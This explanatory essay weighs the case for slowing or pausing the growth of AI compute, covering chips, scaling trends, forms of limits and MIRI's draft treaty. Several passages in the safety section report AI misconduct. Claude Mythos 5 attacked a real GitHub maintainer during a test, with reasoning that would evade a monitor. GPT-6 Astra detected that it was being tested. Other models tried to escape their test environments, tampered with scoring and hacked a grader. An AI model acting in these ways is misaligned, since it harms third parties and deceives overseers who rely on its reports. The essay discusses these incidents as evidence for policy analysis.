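# The case for slowing or pausing the growth of AI computing power

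## What AI compute is and which parts of it could be slowed

AI compute is the computing power used to develop and run artificial intelligence. It comes from specialized chips, thousands of which work together in data centers. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the world's supply roughly tripled in 2025 and that spending on chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

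Some AI safety researchers, campaigners, legislators and critics of economic growth want to slow, cap or stop this build-out. Some fear AI that people could not control, while others object to what data centers consume and to who decides where they are built. Their opponents doubt that less compute would slow AI by much, expect rivals to break any agreement, or think the benefits lost to delay would outweigh the danger avoided.

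### Chips and data centers

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Training the model and using it both consist mostly of multiplying and adding. Many of these operations don't depend on each other's results, so AI chips can do enormous numbers of them at the same time. One such operation is called a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second and the size of a training run in total FLOP.

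AI chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of total computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore uses H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the industry's main AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The conversion divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. These peak rates come from the chips' specifications, and real performance can differ.

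Very few companies can make these chips. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of them, but TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading ones, mostly in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. TSMC depends on fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. Huawei uses a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

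A data center houses the chips, powers and cools them, and links them so that thousands can work on one job. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will cost $32 billion and have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

### Training, experiments and inference

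Developers use the same chips for different kinds of work. Training produces a model or improves one. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or do a task. Researchers also need experiment compute to test ideas for better methods, often at small scale, before they commit to a large run.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three companies' spending on compute for research and development went to the final training runs behind their released models. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the smaller Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that the companies never released. The sample is small, and the percentages are shares of spending, not of computation. The final runs' share of computation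 was probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

Inference is the other large use of compute. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between R&D and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, R&D took the larger share.

### Why more compute has produced more capable models

In the main stage of training, a language model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program adjusts the model's numbers so that the prediction would have been a little better. A larger model has more numbers to store patterns in, and more text contains more patterns. Increasing either one takes more arithmetic, and doubling both takes about four times the FLOP. Researchers found that prediction errors fall smoothly as the model, data and compute grow, so a developer could get a better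 model by spending more, without waiting for a new idea.

In later stages of training, the model attempts many problems in mathematics or programming, and the training program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. More compute allows more attempts. A finished model also tends to do better when it can reason at length before answering, which uses more inference. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* attributes recent progress mainly to scale, but it also shows that a change of method can add a lot. Its index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning.

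Researchers often define effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. A better method lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute, or a higher capability with the same compute. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, then 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with the new method is equivalent to 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with the old one.

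Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure than the number of chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues start from an earlier estimate that training methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a gain of about 3 times a year from the falling price of running openly available models, so its figure describes inference. With training compute growing fivefold a year, rates like these would mean that effective compute grows twelve to fifteen times a year.

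That calculation treats methods and compute as independent, which they may not be. In small-scale tests and a survey of other work, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold of the 22,000-fold gain. They trace much of the rest to methods that help more at larger scale. If so, a limit on compute would also hold back some of the progress in methods, because these methods help less in smaller training runs.

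### How fast compute is growing

The compute stock is the chips already installed, and compute growth is the rate at which companies add new ones. A limit can affect the two quite differently. Frontier AI, in the last row below, means the most capable models at a given time. The rates are Epoch AI's, some converted here between yearly growth and doubling time.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
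|---|---|---|
| All AI compute sold to date (during 2025) | 3× | about 7.6 months |
| Compute of the chips sold each quarter (since 2024) | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Largest single data center (since August 2024) | about 3.3× | 7 months |
| Training compute of frontier language models (since 2020) | 5× | 5.2 months |

By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running, because installation takes time. In its *Data Insights* for November 2026, Epoch AI put growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold over a year, close to the earlier figure. Quarterly additions grew faster in 2023, about sixfold, but from a far smaller base. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, now holds the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, while the largest in August 2024 held about 80,000, according to Epoch AI's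 data.

The figure for training runs is less certain for recent models, because developers have disclosed little about their closed models since early 2025. The largest run in a summary of Epoch AI's findings is the one for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 30% of peak speed would take more than six months to complete it. Newer models have probably used more compute. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, gives an informed guess of 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for a leading 2026 model.

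Training runs can grow faster than the world's stock of chips only while developers train for longer or use a larger share of those chips. Developers still have some room to increase their share, because the five with the most compute probably used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems such as Instagram's, and other uses.

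### Five things a limit could act on

A data center moratorium is a temporary legal ban on building or enlarging data centers. It slows the growth of compute but leaves existing chips running. If the ban exempts projects already under way, its effect is delayed, because a site that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. Owners of existing sites can also replace old chips with new ones during the ban. Each year's leading chips do roughly 40% more computation per watt than the previous year's, so a data center can gain compute even if its power supply is fixed.

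A limit on chip production would also slow growth, and it would affect every country that buys the chips. Its effect depends on whether chipmakers hold output steady or stop producing. They sold around 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Had they held output at that level, the stock of 20 million would have reached 33 million a year later and 47 million the year after, growing by two thirds and then by two fifths. To keep the stock constant, output would have to fall until it only replaced worn-out chips. A ban on new chip factories alone would take even longer to have an effect. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a new cutting-edge factory takes four to five years from commitment to production. As long as the leading developers use less than half of all AI compute, they could also keep expanding for a while by outbidding everyone else.

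A ceiling on the size of a single training run restricts one use of the chips without changing the stock or its growth. The idea has precedents, since several governments already attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, though a duty to report is much weaker than a ban. A developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at the same time, and a ceiling at that scale would leave all those chips free for smaller runs, experiments and inference. A fixed ceiling also becomes less restrictive every year, because better methods can train more capable models with the same number of FLOP.

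If a limit applies only to the chips that any one party may hold, the total can keep growing as long as enough parties share it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. A limit on ownership alone would miss OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all the chips they use, so it would also have to cover chips that a party controls but doesn't own. The parties could also be countries, whose shares are just as uneven. About 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

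The remaining target is the use of chips for AI research. Restricting it would also change how people use the stock of chips without changing the stock's size or growth. Companies could keep serving customers while their researchers lost some or all of their compute for experiments. The two uses are hard to tell apart because they share the same chips and because researchers increasingly hand their work to AI agents, which run on inference. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the value of the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. An inspector would have to decide whether an agent that writes the code for an experiment counts as a product in use or as research.

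### From the 2023 letter to 2026

The first widely known appeal for a pause was aimed at training runs. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not stop quickly. No leading developer paused. The signatories did not ask for limits on large pools of compute, only for oversight and tracking.

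In October 2025 the same institute organized the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the methods behind today's AI. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The prohibition had no end date, whereas the pause proposed in 2023 had a minimum length. The statement proposed no limits on chips, data centers or FLOP, which left open how the prohibition would be enforced.

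In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in Congress for a moratorium on new AI data centers, and employees of AI companies added their own open letter to the debate. People who want restraint now fall roughly into three camps. Supporters of a halt want to stop frontier AI development, the production of AI chips, or both. Supporters of pacing would let development continue at a controlled speed. Advocates of degrowth want rich economies to reduce their material and energy use in a planned way, to respect ecological limits and support well-being, and they would cut back data centers, among other things, because of their demand for electricity.

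## The argument that building more compute is itself a danger

Most fears about AI concern what a particular model might do. People who want to limit compute also argue that each year's new chips raise the danger, whoever buys them and whatever models run on them. The strongest form of their argument has five premises.

1. AI beyond some level of capability is dangerous until people know how to make it safe, and safety work is behind.
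2. More compute brings that level closer.
3. Installed chips are a standing capacity. Whoever first has a dangerous model can at once run it in very many copies.
4. Chips are hard to recall, and tracing them gets harder as they spread and as methods improve, so waiting closes off options.
5. The money already invested gives companies, lenders and governments a stake in continuing.

These premises support one another, but rejecting one doesn't require rejecting the others. Someone who thinks compute has little effect on the pace of progress can still worry about how many copies of a dangerous model the world's chips could run.

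### The state of safety work

Nobody has yet permanently lost control of an AI system, so the evidence that safety work is behind is indirect. It comes from how current models behave when testers relax their restrictions, and from how well researchers can explain and correct that behavior.

On July 28, 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cybersecurity test. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had given the AI agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to learn what an attacker could do with the models. One of the models was Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected security partners. Its task was to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it tried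 unsuccessfully to attack a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It submitted malicious code and invented identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

The institute's researchers tested whether the model had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. They gave it a summary of its actions so far and repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). When asked separately, the model would agree that attacking was harmful. In its written reasoning, however, it wrongly concluded that the target was simulated, and the researchers never saw it mistake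 a simulated target for a real one. Anthropic acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed the behavior, because the false reasoning made the actions look justified.

These results come only from cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic's general-release models run with safeguards that were off in July. The behavior also varies between models. Kumari writes that when Anthropic reran the episode from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs and three other models did so in 0 to 13%. In September AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

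Researchers are also losing some of their ability to see what a model is doing. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies models' internal workings, had turned from its long-term aim of fully explaining those workings toward research likely to help safety within about 18 months. The reasons included the need to investigate recent incidents and the concern that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become a less dependable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The team's change of priorities doesn't show that its earlier program failed. The difficulty of monitoring is stronger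 evidence for the premise, because it comes from the same growth in ability that makes monitoring more important.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a clear case of development moving faster than safety checks. Some of the practice tasks used in the later stages of training have flaws that let a model earn a high score by cheating. By spring 2026, the company was producing new tasks faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month, and during that time it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for various problems.

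The company's researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating to see what such flaws can do. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's public models behaved much better in the same simulations. The episode supports the premise, because haste let a known source of bad behavior into training. It also shows that a month's freeze at one company can repair some of the damage, although Anthropic admits that flawed tasks still get through.

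Some evidence is more hopeful. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that researchers can already understand most neurons, the small units inside a model, even in very large models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, about 90% of the neurons had one main function. Some researchers at OpenAI called the work a historic breakthrough. In *I Can See Everything*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks it is important but sees no sign that it will soon solve interpretability, let alone make AI safe. Knowing what each neuron does is also some way from knowing why billions of them together produce a decision to attack.

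Even some leading developers accept that safety work is behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. He believes even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress.

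Both are judgments, because nobody knows at what level of capability the danger begins. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop rather than just slow down. That conclusion holds if the edge may be close, but slowing down could be enough if the edge is far away and the fog is lifting.

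### How compute brings the danger closer

Compute is best known for raising capability through larger training runs, but it also matters after training. AISI showed in 2026 that raising an agent's compute limit changes the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast frontier capabilities appear to improve. A model that is harmless with little compute could therefore be dangerous with more.

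Compute can increasingly replace researchers as well. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is one of the most detailed arguments for a worldwide stop. It treated human skill as the main source of better methods and estimated that the number of people with the right skills was probably in the hundreds or low thousands. A year later, Amodei reported that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was increasingly able to help build its successors. If AI agents do the research, a company with more chips can do more of it, so chips contribute to better methods as well as bigger training runs.

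Skeptics answer that efficiency gains may matter more than chips. If the compute used for frontier training stopped growing but methods kept improving by a factor of 2.5 to 3 a year, effective compute would still grow by that factor, instead of the factor of 12 to 15 that the two trends give together. Progress would slow but not stop, and estimates of how much time this would gain differ widely. The delay would be longer if Gundlach and colleagues are right that many methods help most at large scale. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes part of the objection, since its plan would also restrict research on AI methods.

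Safety research also needs chips. After a swarm of its agents attacked outside systems in 2026, OpenAI said it was putting significantly more compute into monitoring its models' written reasoning so it could step in sooner. Anthropic had to train one of its larger models for its experiment with flawed tasks. More capable models are also more useful to study. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently on their own or deceive to any significant degree, and that researchers can learn far more from today's models.

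A limit on compute would therefore slow work on both capabilities and safety, and it would help only if it slowed capabilities more. Anthropic's account of its difficulties in early 2026 gives some reason to think it would. The account describes a shortage of human judgment. A person had to rule on every practice task that the automatic checks flagged, and reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings. More chips would not have supplied more reviewers, though better AI might one day do part of their job. Monitoring can also run on existing chips, which a limit on new chips would leave in place. A limit on using chips for research would harm safety work more, unless it exempted safety experiments and inspectors could recognize them.

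### Installed chips as a standing capacity

A trained model is a file, and any suitable chip with enough memory can help to run it. Training takes months, but when it ends the same chips are free to run the result, and the owner can send the file to other data centers. The number of copies that can run at once depends on three quantities:

copies = chips × (output per chip ÷ output per copy)

Suppose, in round figures, that an imaginary language model uses 200 billion of its numbers to produce each token (a word or piece of a word), with one multiplication and one addition for each number. That takes 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token. An H100 can do about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second at its peak in 8-bit arithmetic, but chips that generate text run far below their peak because they spend much of the time moving data. At 5% of the peak, the chip does 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second,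 enough for 250 tokens per second. If each copy of the model works at 50 tokens per second, much faster than a person can write, one H100-equivalent can run five copies.

| Chips available | H100-equivalents | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| Largest data center in August 2024 | 80,000 | 400,000 |
| Colossus 2 in 2026 | 1.5 million | 7.5 million |
| All chips running at the end of 2025 | 12–16 million | 60–80 million |

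Because the copies would run around the clock, 7.5 million of them would work as many hours in a week as about 31 million people with 40-hour jobs. This estimate depends on its assumptions, and if the model needed ten times as much arithmetic per token, the same hardware could run only a tenth as many copies.

The number of copies of this model grows in proportion to the stock of chips, so if compute capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, the number of copies does too. Better methods for running models provide a further gain of about threefold a year, according to *The Price of Progress*. Together, the two trends would allow nearly eight times as many copies at the same level of capability after one year, and about 60 times as many after two.

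A limit on chip production would reduce the number of copies only gradually. If chipmakers had held output at its 2025 level, the stock of chips after one year would have been 33 million H100-equivalents, compared with 52 million at 2.6-fold growth, so there would have been 37% fewer copies. After two years, there would have been about two thirds fewer.

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 suggests what many copies of a model could do together. As Amodei describes it, a swarm of the company's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. But ordinary computers would be of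 little use for running more copies of the model, because AI chips are typically tens to thousands of times faster at this work than the processors in consumer machines, according to If Anyone Builds It. A runaway model would need AI chips to multiply, so the number of chips available would limit how many copies it could run.

There are several reasons to discount the largest figures in the table. No company controls all the world's chips, so a developer with a dangerous model could run it on the chips it owns or rents but would have to buy, rent or steal access to any others. The same is true of someone who stole the model, or of the model itself. Copies of a model also share the same blind spots, so a million of them are not equivalent to a million independent experts, and those doing research would have to wait for experiments that need chips of their own. Defenders can run copies too,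 for example to monitor other copies or to find and fix weaknesses in software, although whoever has the best model first would have a head start.

The number of copies may also stop mattering beyond some point. If 400,000 copies were enough to cause a catastrophe, halving 7.5 million copies would not prevent one. This part of the argument therefore supports a severe or early limit much better than it supports a modest slowdown. It doesn't depend on how fast AI is advancing, though, because the chips already installed could run a dangerous model whenever it arrived.

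### Why waiting may close off options

Chips last for years and can change hands, so a government that later decides there are too many would first have to find them. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that stopping AI development gets harder every month, because new chips go to more places and better methods reduce the number of chips that a dangerous training run needs. Running a model takes much less hardware than training it, so once AI systems can do part of AI research, people could copy them and continue the research with fewer chips.

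The best reply to this argument is that large sites are currently easy to find. According to the same source, training a leading model took more than 100,000 chips in 2025, each using about as much power as an average American home. A site of that size needs large transmission lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Hiding it inside a mountain would not solve the power problem. The bunker at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado has diesel generators that could probably run about 10,000 advanced chips, but they would burn about one tank truck of fuel a day. Running 200,000 chips would take 20 trucks a day.

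Any inspection method that depends on the size of a site works only while dangerous runs stay large, so it becomes less reliable as methods of training improve. If they improved threefold a year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 33,000 after one year and 11,000 after two. It would then nearly fit in the bunker, with one truck a day. After four years it would need about 1,200 chips, which might fit in an ordinary commercial building. Faster chips would reduce the number further. The number would fall more slowly if many of the gains appear only in large runs, and a ban on publishing research could also slow the decline.

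Openly released models shorten the time available. Anyone can download their weights, the numbers that make up the model, and nobody can take them back. In mid-2026 AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. To limit the use of such a model, a government would have to watch every site with enough chips to run it, and there are many more of those than sites that could train it.

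The closing window for intervention is a good reason for governments to start tracking chips now, but a weaker reason to stop chip production. *If Anyone Builds It* itself points out that starting international tracking today could keep later intervention possible, even if governments are not yet convinced of the danger. A register of chips would preserve much of that option at a far lower cost than a halt. Five companies still hold about 71% of the world's AI compute, so most of the register could be compiled quickly.

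Inspectors need physical access to a data center to check what existing chips are doing. Chips designed for verification could allow remote checks, but someone has to manufacture them first. Every chip sold without such features adds to the number that inspectors would have to check in person. A complete stop to production would keep that number from growing, but switching to verifiable chips would require production to continue for a time.

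### How investment creates a stake in continuing

Once a company has bought a chip, it has a strong reason to use it. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2025, according to *If Anyone Builds It*. If the chip uses as much power as an average home, roughly 1.2 kilowatts, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's power costs about $840, or less than 3% of the purchase price. Even an owner who regrets the purchase will keep the chip running as long as customers pay more than it costs to operate. Lenders also want the chips kept running, because the income repays their loans. Governments come to count on the taxes and growth, and may see AI as a strategic asset.

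Anthropic shows how such commitments can build up at a company that wants to be careful. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin, including deals for $500 billion in compute, heavy spending on compute to accelerate AI research, and a revised safety policy that dropped the company's commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Anthropic has since gone public. It began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and soon joined stock indexes, which obliged the funds that track them to buy its shares. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic had warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

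None of this proves that the investment caused the change in policy. Competition could explain the change equally well, and a company with few chips but valuable models would also want to continue. In reply to Calvin, Amodei listed costly decisions as counterexamples, including delaying the release of Mythos, supporting export controls and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

Shortly after its listing, Anthropic also announced that it was delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches is skeptical, because nobody outside the company could check the original date and Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the news, though purchases by index funds may account for some of that. The episode suggests that investors tolerate a short delay, but it doesn't show how they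 would react to a limit that left billions of dollars' worth of chips idle.

Who a limit would hurt also depends on what the government restricts. A ban on using chips would hurt everyone who owns them. A cap on making new ones would hurt chipmakers and data center builders, but it could benefit companies that already own many chips, because scarcity would make those chips more valuable. These companies might come to support such a cap, while smaller rivals would have good reason to object.

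### Cause or risk factor

A risk factor, as the term is used here, makes harm more likely or more severe, but something else has to cause the harm. Dry undergrowth, for example, helps a forest fire catch and spread, but it takes a spark to start one.

Some people think dangerous AI will arrive because developers keep adding chips. Others think the decisive event will be something else, such as a new method, the theft of a model or a decision to run agents without safeguards. They think compute affects how much harm follows and how easily people can contain it.

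If compute is only a risk factor, the premise that more compute brings danger closer is weakened the most. More chips might still help developers find the decisive method sooner, but limiting chips would not reliably gain much time. The premise that safety work is behind is unaffected because it is not about compute. The premise about copies also holds, because it concerns the size of the harm after a dangerous model exists. The premise about the closing window holds too, because governments would still want to know where the chips are, whatever caused the emergency. Investment would still create resistance to limits, but that resistance would matter less if the limits achieved less.

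The two views lead to different policies. If compute is a cause, the value of slower growth depends on how well people use the time it gains. If it is a risk factor, policymakers have to weigh slower growth against other ways of reducing the same risk, such as protecting models from theft, inspecting large sites and monitoring agents. Some of these could cost less and leave ordinary users with the benefits of new chips.

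The answer also depends on which harm people fear. Some damage, such as that from a wave of cyberattacks, grows with the number of AI copies, so a third fewer copies could mean appreciably less damage. Extinction doesn't come in degrees, so for people who fear it most, the size of the stock of compute matters only if it affects whether a hostile AI could succeed or whether people could still stop it.

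## The position that chip production and large training runs should stop

People who want a halt are mostly worried about extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like today's methods and understanding. Both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The case for a halt doesn't require their degree of certainty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 report that includes a draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team argue that a 10% chance of extinction is already too high. They point out that governments strictly regulate nuclear power and other industries to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less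 likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

Nobody can reliably predict how much training makes a model dangerous, so Scher and colleagues want limits well below any level that might be. The reason for this caution is that governments can lift an unnecessary halt but can't reverse an extinction. This argument assumes that a halt lowers the risk. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a secret project came close to superintelligence, governments might have to choose between letting it go ahead and abandoning the agreement so they could build their own.

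### Why the camp rejects smaller steps

Companies that slow down on their own lose ground to rivals. OpenAI paused training new models in 2026 after a swarm of its agents broke out of testing, but had resumed by mid-September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether GPT-6 Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway. The model detected that it was being tested in about half of the safety tests. OpenAI's safety rules also let it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

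A single country could not sustain a halt alone for long either. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the rules elsewhere, developers in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would press other countries to join.

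Waiting for clearer signs of danger would make a halt harder to enforce. An agreement can focus on training as long as existing models are fairly safe to run. Once a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or could do much of AI research itself, inspectors would also have to control inference, which would mean checking what people use their models for.

Scher and colleagues doubt that better defenses would be enough. Some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may be far cheaper to use than to defend against. Even in cybersecurity, where defenders might eventually win, attackers could have the advantage for a time. Scher and colleagues also doubt that AI will do the safety research, as many developers hope. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones may become dangerous before they solve it.

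Each of these objections shows how one measure could fail, but none shows that a combination, such as outside inspection, slower training and stronger defenses, must fail. Supporters of a halt reply that a plan that might work is not good enough when everyone's life is at stake.

### The MIRI agreement's limits on training

The draft sorts training runs by size.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
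| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |

A developer planning a run in the middle range would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China would be on site, and either country's inspectors could refuse to allow the run. The run could use only methods on an approved list, and the agreement's technical body could stop it if the model showed worrying abilities. That body could also grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

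The ban on training runs starts at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, far below what the most advanced models use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, three times the limit. Grok 4 took about 500 times the limit, and a leading 2026 model may have taken about 1,300 times. Scher and colleagues chose a low number partly because better methods could produce more capable models with the same amount of computing.

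The separate limit on further training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and had openly released many of them. A treaty could not stop people from using the released models, but it could stop anyone from improving them with large amounts of compute.

### Registering and gathering the chips

A FLOP limit is hard to enforce if inspectors don't know where the chips are, so the draft requires every group of linked or co-located chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a registered, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover few private individuals.

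Scher and colleagues derive the figure of 16 H100s from the training limits. At half of their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s do about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second, so they would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. An unregistered group could therefore do small runs, but a banned run would be impractical. On the same assumptions, a data center with 100,000 H100s would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in under three hours. Occasional visits to such a site would be useless, so the draft provides for continuous monitoring.

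Countries would have 120 days to find these chips, list them and bring them into registered facilities. Large data centers could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of small groups of chips might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each country would update its register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Scher and colleagues concede that groups of fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult to find.

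The draft would let factories keep making AI chips only if inspectors could follow each one from manufacture to installation. The United States and China could also agree to cap yearly output at a level that replaced old chips and let the total stock grow modestly. The cap would prevent a country from building up a large stock of chips within the rules and then leaving the agreement. Without the cap, the compute stock could keep growing under MIRI's plan, although nobody could use it for large training runs.

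### Checking what the chips do

Training usually requires much faster connections between chips than inference does, because the chips keep exchanging updates to the model. Inspectors could replace a data center's fast cables with slow ones, so that it could still serve customers but large training runs would be impractical. They could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the work its operator declares to check that the results match.

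If these methods did not give enough assurance, the owners would have to switch the chips off. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that this would end the economic benefits of running current models and make restraint much more expensive. A plan that lets chatbots and coding tools keep working could become a near-total shutdown if the inspectors' tools proved unreliable.

In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously have the ability to advance superintelligence much just by running. The draft relies on this assumption, which is far weaker now that AI agents do much of the work of researchers at the leading companies. Slow cables would not stop the agents from designing better training methods, so inspectors would have to read at least some of what the agents were doing. Scher and colleagues describe this as much harder than detecting training.

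### The ban on some research

A fixed limit on FLOP restricts less as training methods improve. If methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, after about six and a half years a permitted run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would match a run of 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP with today's methods. This could take longer if many of the gains appear only in large runs, or a single discovery could make it happen sooner. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold.

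The draft would therefore restrict research into training general-purpose AI more efficiently or across many small sites. It would also restrict work on faster AI chips and new ways to manufacture them. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue if it did not improve AI's general capabilities.

Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but that a halt would not last without such restrictions. They think enforcement is possible because the field is small. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview them, keep track of where they work and protect whistleblowers. Enforcement seems more plausible for large projects than for small ones, and Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary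 computers could pursue an entirely different approach to AI. AI agents that do research weaken the plan further, because inspectors can't find them by keeping track of people.

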